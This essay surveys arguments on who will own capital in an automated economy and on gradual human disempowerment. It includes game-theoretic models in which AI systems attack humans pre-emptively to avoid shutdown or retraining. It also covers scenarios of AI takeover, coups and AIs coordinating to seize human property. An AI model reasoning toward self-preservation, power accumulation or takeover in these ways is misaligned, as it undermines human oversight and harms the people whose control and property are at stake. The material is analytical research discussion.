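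The economist Richard Freeman has long argued that workers must own part of the machines that replace them. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* describes possible schemes, including shares in the firm, stock options and pay that depends on profits. Freeman (2018) concludes that workers and citizens will need to own a larger share of capital than they do today. Schemes tied to employment would have to start before workers lose their jobs.

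On Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes that workers insure themselves against losing their jobs to machines. Ordinary investments, such as index funds, would be split into two claims. The first gives its holder the investment if machines suddenly take most jobs before a set date, for example if the share of people in the labor force falls from over 35% to under 10% within ten years. The second gives its holder the investment if that doesn't happen. If investors put the chance at 10%, the first claim on a $100 investment should cost around $10. A worker who spent $100 on such claims would own $1,000 worth of index funds if the jobs disappeared, and probably more if automation had raised the funds' value.

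Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, though, $300 buys a payout of $30,000, which is one year's pay. Replacing the income permanently would take $600,000 at a 5% return, and insuring that amount would cost $6,000 a year. If automation pushed returns up to 30%, a payout of $100,000 would be enough, at a cost of $1,000 a year. Many American workers could afford that, but most of the world's workers could not.

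### Opening AI firms to investors everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership of the most important AI firms more widely. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and would encourage people worldwide to buy shares. Governments would set rules for responsible development, and the companies would strengthen their corporate governance. Bostrom also wants the arrangement to reduce the risk of expropriation.

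In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom describes the model as basically the status quo, or something the status quo imperfectly approximates. He is not strongly convinced of it, but wants a worked-out option to compare with a government-run Manhattan Project or a new international organization. Trammell mentions a more drastic version, in which the leading countries merge their AI efforts into a few giant public companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities.

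Open investment would directly address the problem that most people cannot buy shares in private AI firms. A teacher in Kenya could buy the same shares as a Californian venture fund, and governments of countries without AI companies could buy some for their citizens. It would do less about existing inequality, because people can buy only what they can afford. If an AI company grows a hundredfold, $100 worth of shares becomes $10,000 and $1 million worth becomes $100 million. The ratio between the two holdings stays the same, and a person with nothing to invest still has nothing. Late buyers would also gain less than early ones, since the share price would already reflect much of the expected growth. Giving people shares, a different policy known as universal basic capital, would reach those who cannot buy them.

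### If AI systems could buy the shares

If AI systems cannot own anything, and people can still take money out of the firms they own, all income from capital goes to people, whatever the rate of growth or amount of automation. Foundations complicate this because they have no shareholders. If an AI system ran one and could interpret its mission freely, the foundation's money would be close to AI-owned, even if the law prohibited AI ownership.

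If AI systems may own assets, people's initial ownership of everything is a much weaker guarantee that they will keep the income. Mowshowitz argues that AI systems would then end up with all the capital, since systems instructed to seek the best returns would get them. But people can hire AI investors too, so the human share would fall only if something else also happened, such as wealth leaking to independent systems or people spending faster than AI systems do.

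An AI buyer that understood an asset much better than its human owner could also talk the owner into selling too cheaply. A good AI adviser would be some protection, but *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who can afford only weaker or fewer agents may get worse terms when agents negotiate with each other. Households with the smallest holdings would then be the easiest to buy out.

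Even sales at a fair price could transfer the firms to AIs. Retired people today live partly by selling shares, often to younger people who are saving from their wages. After full automation, the young would have no substantial wages to save, and the remaining buyers would be rich people, foundations and, if the law allowed it, AIs. If people sold 2% of their shares to AIs every year and spent the proceeds, the human stake in those firms would halve in about 34 years. If the law forbade AI ownership, retired people would sell those shares to richer humans instead.

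## How could a shrinking economic share become a loss of political power?

Someone who has sold all their shares can still vote. But in January 2025, AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that votes and other formal rights might protect people much less once AI does most of the work. People could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system rebelled or tried to seize power.

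### Why institutions have served people

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that Western states have treated their citizens well for 200 or 300 years because those states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

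AI could remove the need for human workers one role at a time, without anyone wanting the overall result. Once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that still uses human surgeons looks reckless, even if its managers would prefer to keep them. Companies that keep slower, more expensive human staff lose business to those that don't.

People lose their wages, and investors see little point in paying for universities when machines offer a better return. A government that can raise money and armies without its citizens also has less reason to educate them or share power with them.

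The argument also applies to culture. Societies whose customs did them serious harm used to change or die out. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. If machines do all the work, a society can adopt ideas that are bad for people without becoming poorer or weaker. AI systems would also produce much of the culture, partly by talking to one another.

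Economic and political losses make each other worse. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they automate more and have more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of power could become effectively irreversible, and could even end in human extinction because keeping people alive takes a lot of resources.

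*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of political power as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen even if people remained numerous and prosperous.

### Control without ownership

Most of these steps don't require AI systems to own anything. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe how people would hand decisions over to AI to cut costs and gain market share. Those who preferred to keep some discretion would have to give it up because their competitors had. If an AI can set a price in one second and a manager takes ten minutes to approve it, the approval makes the decision take about 600 times as long. Growiec and Prettner expect the handover to be irreversible.

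AI systems could therefore run companies, write most of the news and draft most laws while people held every share. But Tom Davidson, who researches how small groups might use AI to seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this would not disempower everybody. If AI systems earn nothing, or only their running cost, the income from capital goes to its human owners. Competition gives those owners no reason to let an AI keep money, since they can let it run a business without oversight and still take the profits.

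Davidson found little in the paper to explain why AI systems would come to own capital. If they don't, the more likely result is that a small group of people ends up with nearly all the wealth and power. Davidson guesses that a scenario in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

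Davidson, making the best case for the opposite view, suggests that a cultural change could lead to AI ownership. Suppose a company gains an edge by using AI systems that spend part of the proceeds on their own projects. Its owners get richer than their rivals and have a reason to believe the arrangement is fair. They may come to support AI rights, or decide that making paperclips, if that is what an AI wants, is as good a use of resources as any. Each owner's share of human wealth grows even as the human share of all wealth shrinks. Davidson finds this more convincing than expected, but still much less worrying than AI systems that deliberately seek power.

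### What AI ownership would add

AI ownership would change what the economy produces, because companies make what buyers will pay for. If people spend 400 units out of 1,000 and AIs that own assets spend the other 600, three-fifths of output serves the AIs' purposes. A chemical company might then earn more from coolants for chips than from medicines. If people owned everything, AI managers might still order a lot of coolant, but people could take out the profits and spend them on medicine.

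AI systems that own assets could also pay for lobbying and media. Suppose people own $99 trillion and AI systems own $1 trillion. If people spend 0.01% of their wealth a year on politics, or $9.9 billion, and AI systems spend 1% of theirs, or $10 billion, the AI systems would slightly outspend people. A bigger budget does not guarantee victory, especially for an unpopular cause, but AI systems could have political influence long before they owned half the economy.

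Human-owned companies also lobby against the public interest, but their owners need food, clean air and somewhere to live. These needs limit how far the owners' interests can drift from everyone else's, and an AI owner may have none of them.

### A state that lives on AI taxpayers

A hypothetical government raises $100 billion a year, with $80 billion coming from taxes on workers' pay and spending and $20 billion from companies. A strike that stopped a tenth of all work for a year would cost it about $8 billion. AI then takes over most jobs, and revenue doubles to $200 billion. Workers now pay $10 billion of that, and ten AI-run firms pay $19 billion each. The same strike would now cost the government $1 billion, while losing one of the firms would cost it $19 billion.

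Public spending on people would also stop paying for itself. If educating a child costs the government $150,000 and raises the taxes they pay over their life by $200,000, the government gains $50,000. If work paid almost nothing, the government would get almost none of that money back. Voters may still want schools, but the government would no longer have its own financial reason to fund them.

If people own the ten firms, the government depends on a small group of rich shareholders, some of whom may live abroad. Those shareholders can at least tell the firms to stay in the country and pay their taxes. If AI systems own the firms instead, no human shareholder can overrule them, and they might demand cheap electricity, land or changes to the law in return for staying.

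The government could struggle to tax AI income. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that pays license fees to a foreign AI company, corporate tax reaches almost none of this income in the long run, because local users deduct the fees from their taxable profits and the company books the income abroad. A tax on robots is easy to collect, but it falls on physical machines that earn little economic rent. A levy on AI revenue works much better, so how much the government relies on the company's goodwill depends partly on how it designs its taxes.

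*Public Finance in the Age of AI* divides the change into two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers, and governments can tax what people consume instead of what they earn. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of resources. Taxes on human consumption then cover a shrinking part of the economy, so governments have to tax the AI systems if revenue is to keep up with output.

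### Are oil states a good comparison?

Some governments already get most of their money from rent, usually on oil or gas, rather than from taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states. Harvard's Belfer Center describes Iraq as a textbook case, with crude oil making up 97% of exports and providing 90% of state income. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* describes the political resource curse as the risk that newly resource-rich states will experience authoritarianism and conflict. In a 2001 analysis of more than 100 countries, political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government across regions and income levels. The usual explanation is that a government that needs taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them.

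*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the units of text that AI models process, predicts that AI revenue will have the same effect. It claims that most people in rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens are mostly comfortable but have little say over their rulers, which makes the Gulf states a better warning for an AI economy than the paper suggests.

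Alaska has done better on both counts. *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026), a working paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how the state saves oil royalties in a fund and pays part of the returns to every resident each year. Alaska has high incomes, low inequality and no income tax, but almost nobody has copied its model. Alaska and Norway both had elected governments before oil made them rich, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. Alaska also belongs to a country whose federal government still depends on taxing wages, and a whole world living on AI revenue would have no such outside support.

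The comparison with oil may understate the risk, because oil-rich rulers still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders or change sides, and AI could take over these jobs too. However, citizens might keep more power than they do in oil states, which usually own the oil themselves, if they owned shares in AI firms and had an income that did not pass through the government.

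### How influence could erode without a takeover

Duvenaud expects the early years to feel good for most people, as goods and services get cheaper and better. Politicians would rely on AI advisers and gradually do little more than pass on the AIs' advice. At first, this might even make governments represent voters better.

Meanwhile, people would worry about their jobs, and every party would promise to protect those jobs. Duvenaud doubts that any party could keep the promise, because a country that slowed automation would fall behind its rivals. Voters could replace the government at every election and still not get the policy they wanted.

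People without work might live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Politics would then become a fight over the payments. If $1 trillion is divided equally among 250 million adults, each gets $4,000. If a tenth of them win an extra $1,000 each, the other 225 million lose about $111 each. Every group would have a strong reason to campaign for more, and no other way to get richer. In Rob Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for food. As he admits, the comparison works less well if the total can grow, since people could then campaign together for a bigger budget.

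Governments tolerate disruptive protest today partly because most people have to be at work. Duvenaud thinks a state would collapse if it allowed 30% or 40% of its population to block roads all day. States would therefore restrict protest, and the economy would no longer depend on letting people move around freely. Wiblin pointed out a tension in this account, in which people lose their freedom because they have become such effective activists, and Duvenaud accepted the description.

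Land or energy might later become scarce. A family living on an acre could then look selfish if the same resources could run millions of virtual minds that seemed more deserving. The family might still own the acre, but it would need people in power to defend its claim.

Duvenaud's historical model is the British monarchy, whose kings once held vast power and property but ended up as figureheads. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the king has no say over what it collects or how the money is spent. Critics reply that this history looks more like a violent takeover followed by a long series of concessions than a gradual, peaceful process. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost the throne in 1688 after trying to rule against Parliament's wishes.

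Duvenaud doesn't claim to have a conclusive explanation of why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever. Duvenaud also thinks people are less likely to lose all their influence gradually than to lose some of it gradually, until much of the military is automated, and then the rest quickly in a coup or an AI takeover. Duvenaud's personal estimate of the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 is 70–80%, which includes other dangers from AI.

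### Would votes and regulation be enough?

People would still have the vote, and Arbel and colleagues rely on voters to tax and regulate AI-run companies. Wealth and political power already diverge in democracies. The poorer half of American households own very little of the country's wealth but have roughly half the votes. Retired people do no paid work, yet democratic governments generally treat them well. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that governments look after only the people they need. Workers have their own reasons to support retired people, because they expect to grow old and have parents who already are, whereas nobody would expect to join the AI owners.

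*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) expresses doubt that elections can restrain economic power. It argues that democratic constitutions deliberately limit what voters can do to private owners, so the system is working as intended when it fails to control big technology companies. If the law let AI systems own property, the same limits might protect them from human voters. But the limits also protect human owners, so weakening them would carry a risk for people.

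In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), economist Tyler Cowen questions whether humans were ever in charge, and so whether they have much control to lose. He expects AI to be fairly decentralized, with plenty of human ownership. He argues that any single person is already helpless against the rest of society acting together, but that society almost never unites against someone who is not a criminal. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would unite against humans either.

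Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between states would cause this loss of power even if AI systems didn't collude. Cowen's point about the lone individual is harder to answer. Society may leave individuals alone because the rules that protect one person protect everyone who matters to the economy. Such rules would be less secure for a whole class of people whom nobody needed. But AI systems that own assets may also value stable rules enough to keep them for humans.

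Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out resistance. The argument assumes that every feedback loop makes matters worse and that society drifts toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička draws on sociology and the history of technology to argue that people interpret what is happening to them and organize in response. The expectation of powerful AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology arrived, much as a rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but the conflict could be dangerous, and people would have to act while strikes and tax revenue still gave them leverage.

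Whether workers would act in time is uncertain. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that many people fear AI will take their jobs, but that a majority seem optimistic about its overall impact. Forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable also differ widely, so workers may not know they share an interest.

### Could loyal AI advisers protect people?

An AI adviser that understood politics better than any lobbyist could warn its user about a harmful law and explain how to oppose it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. Davidson adds that the people who run leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose power, and that these people are few enough to reach an agreement.

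However, people with good advice may still be unable to agree. Duvenaud gives the example of a world war that nobody manages to stop, even though everyone can see it coming. Governments might also reserve fully loyal AI for themselves. They would have good reasons to prevent a citizen's AI from helping to build a bomb, and could easily extend the ban to helping organize an effective protest.

*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* raises a further problem. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI representatives, while 1,000 citizens have one each, and all the representatives are equally capable. The company's representatives can share information and follow one plan, but the citizens' representatives serve people who want different things, so they have to negotiate before they can act together.

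Users may not even choose the advisers that serve them best. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a person's beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Some users, for example, asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had the potential to cause the most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality.

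But among conversations that users had rated, the rate of moderate or severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not determine why. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its AI to maximize approval might make it worse at protecting its users' interests. The study measures risks to individuals in single conversations and does not show that humans are losing control of institutions.

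Davidson and defenders of the paper also disagree about whom a government's AI would serve. Davidson asks why officials who saw themselves losing power would not change the AI's goals. Defenders reply that an AI loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both citizens and the state would resist. An AI loyal to the state might instead serve the state's interest in growth and security, leaving officials to approve its decisions. Davidson answers that such an AI should pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people. Much depends on whether those aims are precise enough to bind an AI that interprets them.

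### Is a peaceful loss of influence bad?

Barnett, who expects people to become richer in an economy shared with AI systems, argues that losing relative influence could be acceptable or even good. Barnett distinguishes a violent loss of power, in which AI systems kill people or take their property, from a peaceful one, in which people keep their rights and AI systems gradually acquire most of the wealth, prestige and authority. Few people today regret that the aristocracy lost its dominance, because everyone else gained so much.

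The moral part of the case depends on AI systems having interests that matter morally. Barnett thinks that what researchers mean by aligning an AI is close to parents genetically engineering a child to exist only to serve them, and rewriting the child's mind whenever it develops wishes of its own. Most people would be horrified by this, and Barnett argues that the same objection applies to AI systems if they come to have rich mental lives and preferences. Anyone who doubts that they will can reject this argument and still accept that people might gain materially.

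Davidson defends handing over control on different grounds, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent and that an AI that shared their aims might make better decisions for them. In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, AI has also taken over, but its goals match human flourishing, so the economy grows quickly for people's benefit. They find that a planner acting for humanity, with realistic attitudes to risk, would pay a great deal to avoid even a small chance of AI causing extinction or another catastrophe. The planner might refuse to build such AI if the danger could not be removed. Loss of control is therefore harmful in their model only if it leads to a bad outcome, whereas someone who values self-government for its own sake would consider the loss itself harmful.

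Duvenaud's main answer to those who welcome AI successors is that people should keep the power to decide. If humans flourish for a long time and conclude that the future should belong to other kinds of minds, they can still create that future. If they lose control first, competition will determine what follows, and Duvenaud expects it to favor beings that pursue growth for its own sake. Wiblin objected that the machines might do something valuable that no human would have endorsed, particularly if AI preferences matter too. Duvenaud considers that possible but unlikely, because a future in which people had died or lost everything would probably have gone wrong in other ways.

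The disagreement is partly about whether people could reverse the change. An aristocrat who lost influence in the nineteenth century still lived under laws made by other humans, who had roughly the same needs. Barnett expects the law to protect people as it protects any individual from a far more powerful society. A critic asked whether chimpanzees could ever have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests.

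## Would AI owners have reason to respect human property?

A title deed or a share is worth something only while others honor it. The safety argument for AI property rights is that AI systems with their own savings would have reason to keep the laws that protect those savings, and the same laws would protect people's savings too. On this view, some dilution of human claims is worth accepting in exchange for peace between people and AI systems.

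### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which a company owns its AI system and can switch it off or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. A capable system that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect that attack have a reason to act even sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs, in which each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

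| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0. If the other side doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

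Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts rather than a peace treaty, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke the treaty. An AI system that could own property and sue might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In their model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, compared with 5,000 for an attack, but an attack ends the game while trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001.

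### How patient would the AIs have to be?

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade wins. That is true only up to a point. If each round is worth a fraction d of the round before, trading forever is worth

3 / (1 − d)

This is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994, so each round must be worth more than 99.94% as much as the previous one. At 99.95%, trade is worth 6,000 in total and overtakes the attack after about 3,583 rounds. At 99.9%, trade is worth only 3,000 in total and never overtakes the attack.

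How patient the AI must be depends on the length of a round. If the two sides trade once a day, an AI that values next year at only 81% of this year still prefers trade. If they trade once a year, it must value next year at more than 99.94% of this one. These payoffs are illustrative, but the same comparison applies to realistic sums. An AI system that discounts the future at 5% a year would give up a prize of $100 trillion only for trade worth more than about $5 trillion a year. Patience would help AI owners build wealth faster than people, but it would also give them more reason to keep the peace.

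A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If each round carries a 0.1% chance that people will have nothing left to sell, trade is again worth only about 3,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if human labor loses its value to AI systems, and they rely on comparative advantage to preserve that value. The game must also have no known final round. If both sides knew when human work would become worthless, the AIs would have no reason to refrain from attacking at that point, and people who expected this would have a reason to attack earlier.

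The figure of 1,667 rounds can be falsely reassuring, because in the model an attack cancels whatever the attacker earned before. A real attacker might keep its earlier gains. It would then weigh the prize only against future trade, so a long history of profitable trade would not deter it.

### Trust, and the terms of peace

Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, a player who expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. Suppose an AI system gets 6,000 in total if both sides trade, 5,000 if it attacks while people choose trade, 1,000 if both sides attack, and nothing if it chooses trade while people attack. If it thinks people will choose trade with probability p, it expects 6,000p from trading and 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p) from attacking, so it trades only if p is above 50%. The threshold rises to about 91% if trade is worth 5,100 and falls to about 17% if trade is worth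 10,000.

Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be large. They also suggest granting AI systems rights while the systems are still weak. Doing so would mean giving up the benefits of exploiting them, which would make people's peaceful intentions more believable.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from conflicts between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. In all these cases, each side had something to sell and could hurt the other, which might not be true of people and advanced AI.

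The cost of war gives both sides a reason to avoid it, but it doesn't protect the share of resources people started with. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 95%, they can expect 76% from war and people can expect 4%. Both sides still prefer peace, but people might have to settle for a little over 4%.

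Salib and Goldstein think AI systems would have to be very powerful before they would lose little enough from a war to have reason to start one. They concede that property rights might help a system become that powerful.

### If people have nothing to sell

Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would have reason to respect human property even if they did not need human labor. In Assadi's essay, last revised in January 2026, people may do no useful work and live on income from their property. AI systems leave that property alone because seizing it would alarm every other owner, and each system would have to consider that its own property might be taken next. Each would also find less to buy, because others would work and invest less if they expected to lose the proceeds.

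Assadi sees property as a convention that owners follow because they would lose by breaking it, not as part of human nature. Hunter-gatherers often make successful hunters share their kills, and have sometimes murdered those who refused. On this view, AI systems would not need human instincts to respect property.

In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says he expects AI systems to end up controlling most property more or less whatever people do. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which published *Life after work*.) Under his proposal for AI property rights, people could keep land, shares and data centers but would no longer own the AI systems themselves, much as slaveholders lost their slaves. They would give up this very valuable kind of property in the hope of making the rest safer.

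Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't take it all is that doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere.

But seizing Alaskans' property would also gain other Americans little, roughly $3,000 each. Filan points out that Alaskans would fight back, and that other Americans can easily imagine themselves in the same position. An AI system might not identify with a retired human in that way.

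### What would seizing property cost?

Assadi cites war communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, as evidence that expropriation is ruinous. The government nationalized industry, requisitioned food from peasants and suppressed private trade. Assadi reports that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so the policy cannot have caused the whole collapse.

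The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed. Peasants plant less when they expect to lose the harvest, but retired shareholders have no work to cut back. After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made landlords sell farmland to their tenants at low prices, and all three economies then grew quickly. Governments can evidently take a great deal from people who live on rent without frightening everyone else, if the limits are clear.

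Salib and Goldstein mention a case that supports Assadi's argument better. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. The victims were a distinct minority, but the seizures also hurt foreign merchants who had lent to them, who could not recover their money and became reluctant to trade with Portugal. Human property might therefore be safer if AI owners had lent money to people or held shares in the same companies.

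AI owners as a group would gain from taking human wealth only if doing so destroyed a smaller share of all wealth than people own. If people own a share h, AI owners have 1 − h. If taking the human share would destroy a fraction c of all wealth, AI owners would end up with 1 − c, which is more than 1 − h only if c is smaller than h.

If seizing human property destroyed 10% of total wealth, AI owners would gain a lot by taking a human share of 60%, since their holdings would rise from 40% of the original total to 90%, but they would lose by taking a human share of 5%, since their holdings would fall from 95% to 90%. Dilution therefore weakens the incentive to seize human property, and if the economy had grown a thousandfold, 5% of it would still be 50 times all the wealth that exists today. However, the damage from seizure might shrink as people became less able to resist. A small group of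 AI systems might also seize human property if it could keep the gains and leave others to bear the losses.

### Could AI systems single people out?

Filan's main objection on AXRP is that productive AI systems could follow a clear rule of taking property only from those who produce nothing, so any AI that still worked would know it was safe.

Assadi replies by imagining three kinds of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. All three do useful work now, but better systems will eventually make the A systems obsolete. Like people, they will then have savings but nothing to sell, so they should oppose a rule that takes property from anyone who is no longer useful. The argument assumes that AI keeps improving after people stop working, and that an obsolete system still cares what happens to its savings.

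Owners might instead upgrade the A systems so that they never become obsolete. Assadi answers that people might be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan thinks upgrading people would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade.

Some AI systems might know that they would always be the strongest. In Filan's example, these systems do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and people do none. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might strike or demand higher pay if the strongest ones robbed humans. Filan suggests that the strongest systems could then destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi responds that the weaker systems could threaten to wreck those computers, and that small models may always be cheaper for simple jobs, so the strongest systems would have to rebuild the ones they destroyed. Whether the strongest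 systems have reason to respect human property then depends largely on how easily they could replace the weaker ones.

Filan also asks why people eat pigs if fear of setting a bad example is a strong restraint. More powerful AI systems might one day treat people the same way. Assadi answers that animals don't refrain from killing either, and that most people have never thought about such a future, whereas AI systems will know that stronger ones are coming. But Filan believes that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have thought about that future a great deal.

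### Better coordination, or a single winner

If a convention exists because owners cannot easily act together, it might not survive among AI systems that can. Assadi doubts that AI systems would ever coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties may hide what they know or be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Two systems could inspect each other's weights, but neural networks are hard to interpret. They could also build a third AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might secretly give it a flaw to exploit later.

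AI systems that coordinate better than humans would not necessarily steal human property. Amazon organizes hundreds of thousands of people with methods that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't seize his cart. But both are subject to a government that neither controls, so the comparison is less reassuring if the strongest AI systems also run the courts and the police.

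*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay skeptical that property would survive superintelligent AI, argues that AI systems might respect one another's property and still exclude people. Countries follow international law partly because it serves them better than war, and AI systems could make similar agreements without including humans. Assadi replies that AI systems would have developed within the human property system and would already hold their own savings in it, rather than designing a new system from scratch.

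Filan worries that if there are many AI owners, each might have a small chance of starting to seize property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AI owners and an independent 0.5% chance for each, the chance that at least one starts is 63%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks the others might stop the first offender to protect the system they all depend on.

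Assadi accepts that property rights would not protect people from a single AI system that could do everything it needed by itself. Such a system might emerge if AI improved its own software faster and faster. Assadi thinks the chance of this is only 5–10%, because the number of chips would stay fixed in the meantime and AI could not generate all the data it needed. Assadi also points to the uneven abilities of AI at the time, which could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight, though evidence of this kind quickly becomes outdated.

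Assadi guesses there is a 5–10% risk of human extinction or something similar if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Assadi also agreed with Filan that the proposal would have much less point if developers could keep AI aligned forever. It is mainly insurance against AI values drifting.

### What happened when stronger societies met weaker ones?

Conquerors have rarely taken everything. Assadi notes on AXRP that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and that the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. Assadi also cites the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

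These cases support Salib and Goldstein more than Assadi, because the conquered people were useful to their conquerors. Chinese farmers could pay taxes, and local nobles made governing easier. People who produced nothing could not offer AI systems tax revenue or help with governing.

Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy toward Native Americans with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which Assadi estimates would have required perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in partly forced sales. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government modeled on the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Jackson's administration forced the Cherokees to move west. Assadi blames racism and weak policing, and calls removal irrational because other tribes learned from it not to trust American promises.

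The Cherokee case is a serious problem for the theory. The Cherokees had treaties, farms and a written constitution, and the Supreme Court sided with them in 1832. They still lost their land, and settlers kept trusting their own property rights. The United States took property from one group while protecting it for another, and its economy kept growing. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just, would have cost the tribes around nine-tenths of their land.

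Assadi finds Tasmania the most worrying case. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and Assadi says its small population gradually lost many technologies, though researchers dispute some of the details. British colonists arrived in the early nineteenth century and found no central authority to negotiate with. They killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians and sent most of the survivors to a small island, where many died. Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from those who survived.

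Assadi argues that this case differs from that of AI because the technological gap was enormous from the beginning and the two societies had never shared a property system. Filan replies that the gap between people and AI will presumably become that large too. Assadi agrees, but expects people and AI systems to have lived under the same laws for a long time by then. The Cherokee case suggests that a history of shared laws might not be enough to protect human property.

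### Taking property by law

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether they obey good common law. Someone choosing a country to retire in would look for low prices and safety from theft, and would care much less about the locals' answers to a values survey. Similarly, it would be acceptable for robots to be strange and far more capable than people, as long as they respected people's savings. Hanson thinks people would be safe if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans.

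Law can also take property away. Hanson mentions that a democracy admitting many immigrants might worry that they would vote to overturn the laws it prospered under. AI systems could copy themselves much faster than immigrants arrive. They might not get the vote, but they could still lobby, and people might already have lost much of their political influence.

In an online debate about whether human property would survive, one skeptic asked what would happen if AI systems followed Henry George, the nineteenth-century economist who wanted to tax away the rental value of land. A family with an income of $100,000 might live on land that a data center would rent for $200,000 a year. A 90% tax on that rent would be $180,000 a year. A data center could pay that, but the family could not and would have to sell. The family would also get much less for the land, because buyers seeking a 5% return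 would pay only $400,000 for it, down from $4 million before the tax.

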